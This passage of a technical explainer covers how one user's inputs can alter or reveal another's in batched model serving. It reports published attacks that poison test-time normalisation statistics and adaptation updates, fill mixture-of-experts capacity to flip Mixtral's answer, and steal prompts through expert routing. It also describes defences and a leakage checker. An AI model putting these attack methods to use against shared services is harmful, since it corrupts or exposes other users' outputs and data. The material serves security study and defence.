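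Their influence on each prediction is no weaker than before, because the influence formula for two inputs in the same batch also applies between a stored input and a later one. The attacker must prepare the malicious images before the victims' images arrive, but this may not be a serious obstacle for an attacker who already has the targeted image or only wants to cause general errors. Wu and colleagues' attack worked with substitutes for the other users' images, though the victims' images were still in the same batch as the malicious ones.

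Fixed values are easier to inspect than values that change with every batch. Before using them, the operator can measure the network's accuracy on labelled images from the new conditions and compare the values with those from independently collected batches. A large difference between two batches from the same conditions would be a warning. The operator could also compute the fixed values with a median, which limits how far a minority of malicious images can shift each channel's value.

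Measuring accuracy on labelled images would reveal general damage but could miss a stealthy attack on one particular image. The source of the images used to update the statistics therefore matters more than any later check. An operator can take these images with its own camera, under current conditions, instead of using the first ones the public sends.

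## Do networks without batch normalisation have the same problem?

Networks without batch normalisation do not share normalisation statistics between inputs, so if their weights stay fixed, one input usually cannot change another's prediction. It can if the service updates the weights on test inputs, or if some other calculation in the network runs across the whole batch.

### Why transformers share no statistics

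Most language models and many image classifiers are now transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers. Many transformers use RMS (root mean square) normalisation, which divides the list by its typical size:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2+\epsilon}} .$$

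Others use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the list's mean. Either way, the sums run over the numbers of a single token and don't depend on the batch size. Attention, the transformer's other main operation, combines tokens only within the same image or request. One input's influence on another's normalised values is therefore exactly zero, whereas in a BN layer it was $-(1+z_iz_j)/(n\sigma)$.

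Batch normalisation is still used alongside transformers. Papers from 2026 apply it to gesture recognition and game-playing programs, though research papers are weak evidence of how many products rely on it.

### Weight updates still link inputs

Methods like Tent and SAR can also adjust the learned scales and shifts of other normalisation layers, and the changed values apply to every later input.

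Suppose a network labels an image "dog" when $z+\beta$ is positive and "cat" when it is negative. It computes $z$ from that image alone, and $\beta$ is a learned shift that starts at 0. A clear picture of a dog has $z=2$, which gives a probability of 0.88 for "dog". One step of entropy minimisation with a learning rate of 0.5 makes this prediction more confident by raising $\beta$ to 0.105. The next image has $z=-0.1$, so the network would have labelled it "cat" before the update. Its score is now 0.005, so the network labels it "dog". This learning rate is unrealistically large, but many small steps in the same direction would have the same effect.

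Wu and colleagues tested this link on a ResNet that used group normalisation and adapted by test-time training (TTT), the method with the rotation task. The attacker submitted upside-down images, so the angles TTT treated as correct were wrong by 180 degrees. Each trial had 200 images.

| Upside-down images | Error on benign images, no attack (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.48 | 18.84 |
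| 20 | 14.50 | 21.03 |
| 40 | 14.50 | 25.39 |

The paper identifies the dataset as CIFAR-10-C in the text but as ImageNet-C in the table's caption. The 14.5% error without an attack fits CIFAR-10-C much better.

Forty upside-down images added 10.89 percentage points to the error. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 optimised images added 17.29 points to the error of test-time BN. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but turning images upside down takes no computation and no knowledge of the weights, so the attacker only has to know that the service uses TTT.

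More sophisticated attacks are harder without batch normalisation. Wu and colleagues note that the attacker can no longer ignore the weight update, which makes the search for malicious images much slower.

Neither this experiment nor the earlier attack on TTT by Cong and colleagues used a layer-normalised transformer. The same mechanism exists in such a transformer, but its strength could differ. Ordinary inputs can also reduce accuracy by changing the weights. On images sorted by class, Tent made the group-normalised ResNet-50 less accurate, although it improved the layer-normalised vision transformer.

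For the same protection, keeping a BN network's training statistics and updating only its scales and shifts is no substitute for using a network trained without BN layers. Wu and colleagues tried this restricted update with five methods, and accuracy fell by roughly 15% to 50%. These methods depend on test-batch statistics when the network has BN layers.

### One rounding step for the whole batch

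Quantisation saves memory and time by storing numbers as small integers. With eight bits there are 256 possible values, so the software has to choose a step size. Dynamic quantisation chooses it during use, from the smallest and largest activations it finds:

$$s = \frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{255}, \qquad \hat x = s\cdot\operatorname{round}(x/s) .$$

Some implementations take the minimum and maximum over the whole batch, so one user's activations set the rounding for everyone. Suppose a user's input has the activations 0.26, 0.34 and 2.55, and the batch minimum is 0. The table shows how they are rounded as another user's largest activation grows.

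| Other user's largest activation | Step | 0.26 becomes | 0.34 becomes | 2.55 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 or less | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 2.55 |
| 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 255 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the second row, the network no longer distinguishes 0.26 from 0.34. If these were the scores for two classes, they would tie.

In BN, every input contributes to the mean, but here only the extremes affect the rounding, so an input whose activations stay within the range set by others has no effect. A larger batch doesn't protect against an extreme input, because one input in 200 can determine the maximum by itself, even though it would contribute little to a mean.

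The remedy is to compute a separate range for each input, or to fix the range in advance.

### Competing for places in an expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The language model Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for any one token.

To keep the hardware evenly loaded, many implementations limit how many tokens each expert can take. With $B$ inputs of $T$ tokens, $n$ experts and $k$ experts per token, the limit is

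$$B_e = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right),$$

where $C=1$ gives each expert exactly its even share. The same rule appears in image models: *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) counts the tokens of all the images in the batch, and an expert processes none beyond its limit. An image classifier can therefore have this link without containing a single BN layer.

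One user's tokens can affect another's through their order in the batch. Suppose two users each send two tokens, all four tokens prefer the same expert, and that expert has room for only two. The software goes through the batch in order, so the first user's tokens take both places. The second user's tokens skip the expert and reach the next layer without its contribution. If the second user had been alone in the batch and the expert still had two places, it would have processed both tokens.

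Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, turned this into an attack. The victim asked Mixtral to solve 1+1, and the model's most likely next token was "2". The attacker controlled the other seven inputs in the batch and always put the victim's input last. Each expert could take 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. At the start, 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's filled one expert. The attacker changed tokens at random and kept the changes that helped the attack. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, leaving none for the victim's token, and the model's most likely answer became "1".

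This attacker needed the model's output scores but not its weights. The other conditions favoured the attacker, and Hayes and colleagues call the setting a toy one. Mixtral is not normally vulnerable because it has no capacity limit, so they added one. The attack worked when each expert could take 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens and failed at 50% or more. It also failed when the victim came first in the batch. When the same malicious inputs were tried on two other sums, they changed the answer to one of them, but two sums are too few to show how well the inputs transfer.

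Removing the limit stops the attack but wastes computation and memory. A larger limit or a random batch order also defeated this search, but a better search might still work. For sensitive requests, the operator could run the batch twice in different orders and investigate any significant difference between the outputs.

### Checking a model for leaks

An operator who looked only for BN layers would miss both of these links. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built an automatic check for batch isolation. They designed it to catch changes deliberately planted in a model's structure to mix users' data, but it also finds accidental leaks.

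The checker works on the computation graph, the list of operations that turns inputs into outputs. It gives each user in the batch a numbered label, then follows the labels through every operation and records which users could have influenced each number. If any part of a user's output carries another user's label, the checker flags the model.

Storing every label for each number would take too much memory, so the checker stores only the smallest and the largest. In a batch of three users, a token that belongs to user 2 has the pair (2, 2) and keeps this pair after layer normalisation. A mean over the batch combines all three users, so its result has the pair (1, 3). The two labels differ, which shows that more than one user has influenced the result, and no later operation can make them equal again.

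Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It proved 361 files free of leakage and found leakage in 269. The cause was a dynamic quantisation operation that takes its minimum and maximum over the whole batch. They describe this leak as "potentially difficult to exploit" and did not demonstrate an attack that uses it.

The other 1,050 files received neither verdict, so they could be safe or unsafe. A file can drop out for several reasons, for example because the checker has no rule for one of the file's operations. Each proof also holds only for the input sizes tested, so a model proved safe with one batch size or prompt length needs another check for a different one. The slowest check took under 30 minutes, so repeating it is practical.

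A flag means that influence is possible, but the influence may be too small to change an answer. The check also covers only a single pass through a fixed graph. It should flag test-time BN, because the batch mean mixes the labels, but it would miss influence through weight updates that a service carries between batches outside the graph.

### Changing an output or reading an input

Security researchers distinguish integrity from confidentiality. An attacker breaks integrity by changing another user's output, and confidentiality by learning another user's data. A shared calculation can allow either, because the attacker's inputs affect the victim's output and the victim's input affects the attacker's output.

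The attacks on BN statistics by Wu, Park, Rifat, Nguyen and their colleagues changed predictions but did not try to recover anyone's image, so they demonstrated only a loss of integrity. In principle, though, an attacker could also use the statistics to learn about other inputs in the batch. Take the batch of four with activations 0, 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that an attacker submitted the 0 and the 3 and can see their normalised values, −1.342 and 1.342. These are 2.683 apart and the original activations were 3 apart, so the standard deviation is 1.118, and the mean must be 1.5. All four activations therefore add up to 6, and their squares to 14. The two activations that the attacker cannot see must add up to 3, and their squares to 5, so they are 1 and 2.

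With 198 unseen images, the same calculation would give only their average and spread. A real service also returns labels or probabilities rather than activations. Recovering a particular image from a large batch therefore looks very hard. Learning something general about the other images, such as whether they are foggy, might be much easier, because Li and colleagues could use BN statistics to tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from.

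In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) recovered a victim's entire prompt from a mixture-of-experts model by sharing a batch with the victim. They attacked a two-layer Mixtral with expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it will process. The attack exploited how a standard sorting function handles ties and took about 100 queries per token on average. It is a proof of concept, because the model was small and the attacker must share a batch with the victim repeatedly, but it went further in revealing private data than any of the attacks on BN statistics.

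Privacy researchers avoid BN for a related reason. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single example can change a result by much, and training methods provide it by limiting each example's contribution and adding noise. BN mixes the examples before these methods can separate their contributions. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) therefore used a layer-normalised network instead of a ResNet for its private training.

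*Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the differential privacy guarantee to updates made during use. It proves privacy but only measures robustness. A guarantee for the weight updates alone would not cover statistics that inputs share within a batch. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) concerns a different risk, that a network with BN remembers more about its training examples.

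### When only the rounding depends on the batch

Even a transformer with fixed weights and no calculation shared between inputs can give different answers for the same input in different batches. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total is then 101. Software picks a routine based on the batch size, and different routines add numbers in different orders.

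Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the effect in SGLang, a program that runs language models for many users at once. Changing only the load altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). As with BN, a small change matters most when the top two scores are close. In generated text, one changed token can also alter everything after it.

The effect of batch size is hard to predict. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that always chose its most likely token gave an answer that differed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128. Later repeats did not reproduce this pattern. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tested one small model with prompts of 384 tokens and reports that the gap between the leading scores changed at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in batches of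 32. With 512 tokens it never changed, so a developer who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the batch does not matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) confirmed batch dependence in routines already released.

Batch-invariant inference removes these differences by fixing the order of the additions for each request. SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, have modes that do this, but Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their system, Detent, keeps most of the fast routines and fixes only the values that decide which routine runs. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

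Reproducible results also help training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's text and another trains the model on it. When the two round differently, they compute different probabilities for the same text. In one comparison, training collapsed with the standard settings and stayed stable with Detent.

Batch invariance in this sense would not fix test-time BN. Xin and colleagues assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, so the rest of the batch can affect it only through rounding. BN layers that use test-batch statistics, batch-wide quantisation and mixture-of-experts layers with limited expert capacity all break this assumption. Even with exact arithmetic, their outputs would depend on the other inputs. Rounding differences depend mainly on the size and shape of the batch, not on the contents of the other inputs, so they give an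 attacker much less control over the output than a shared mean does.
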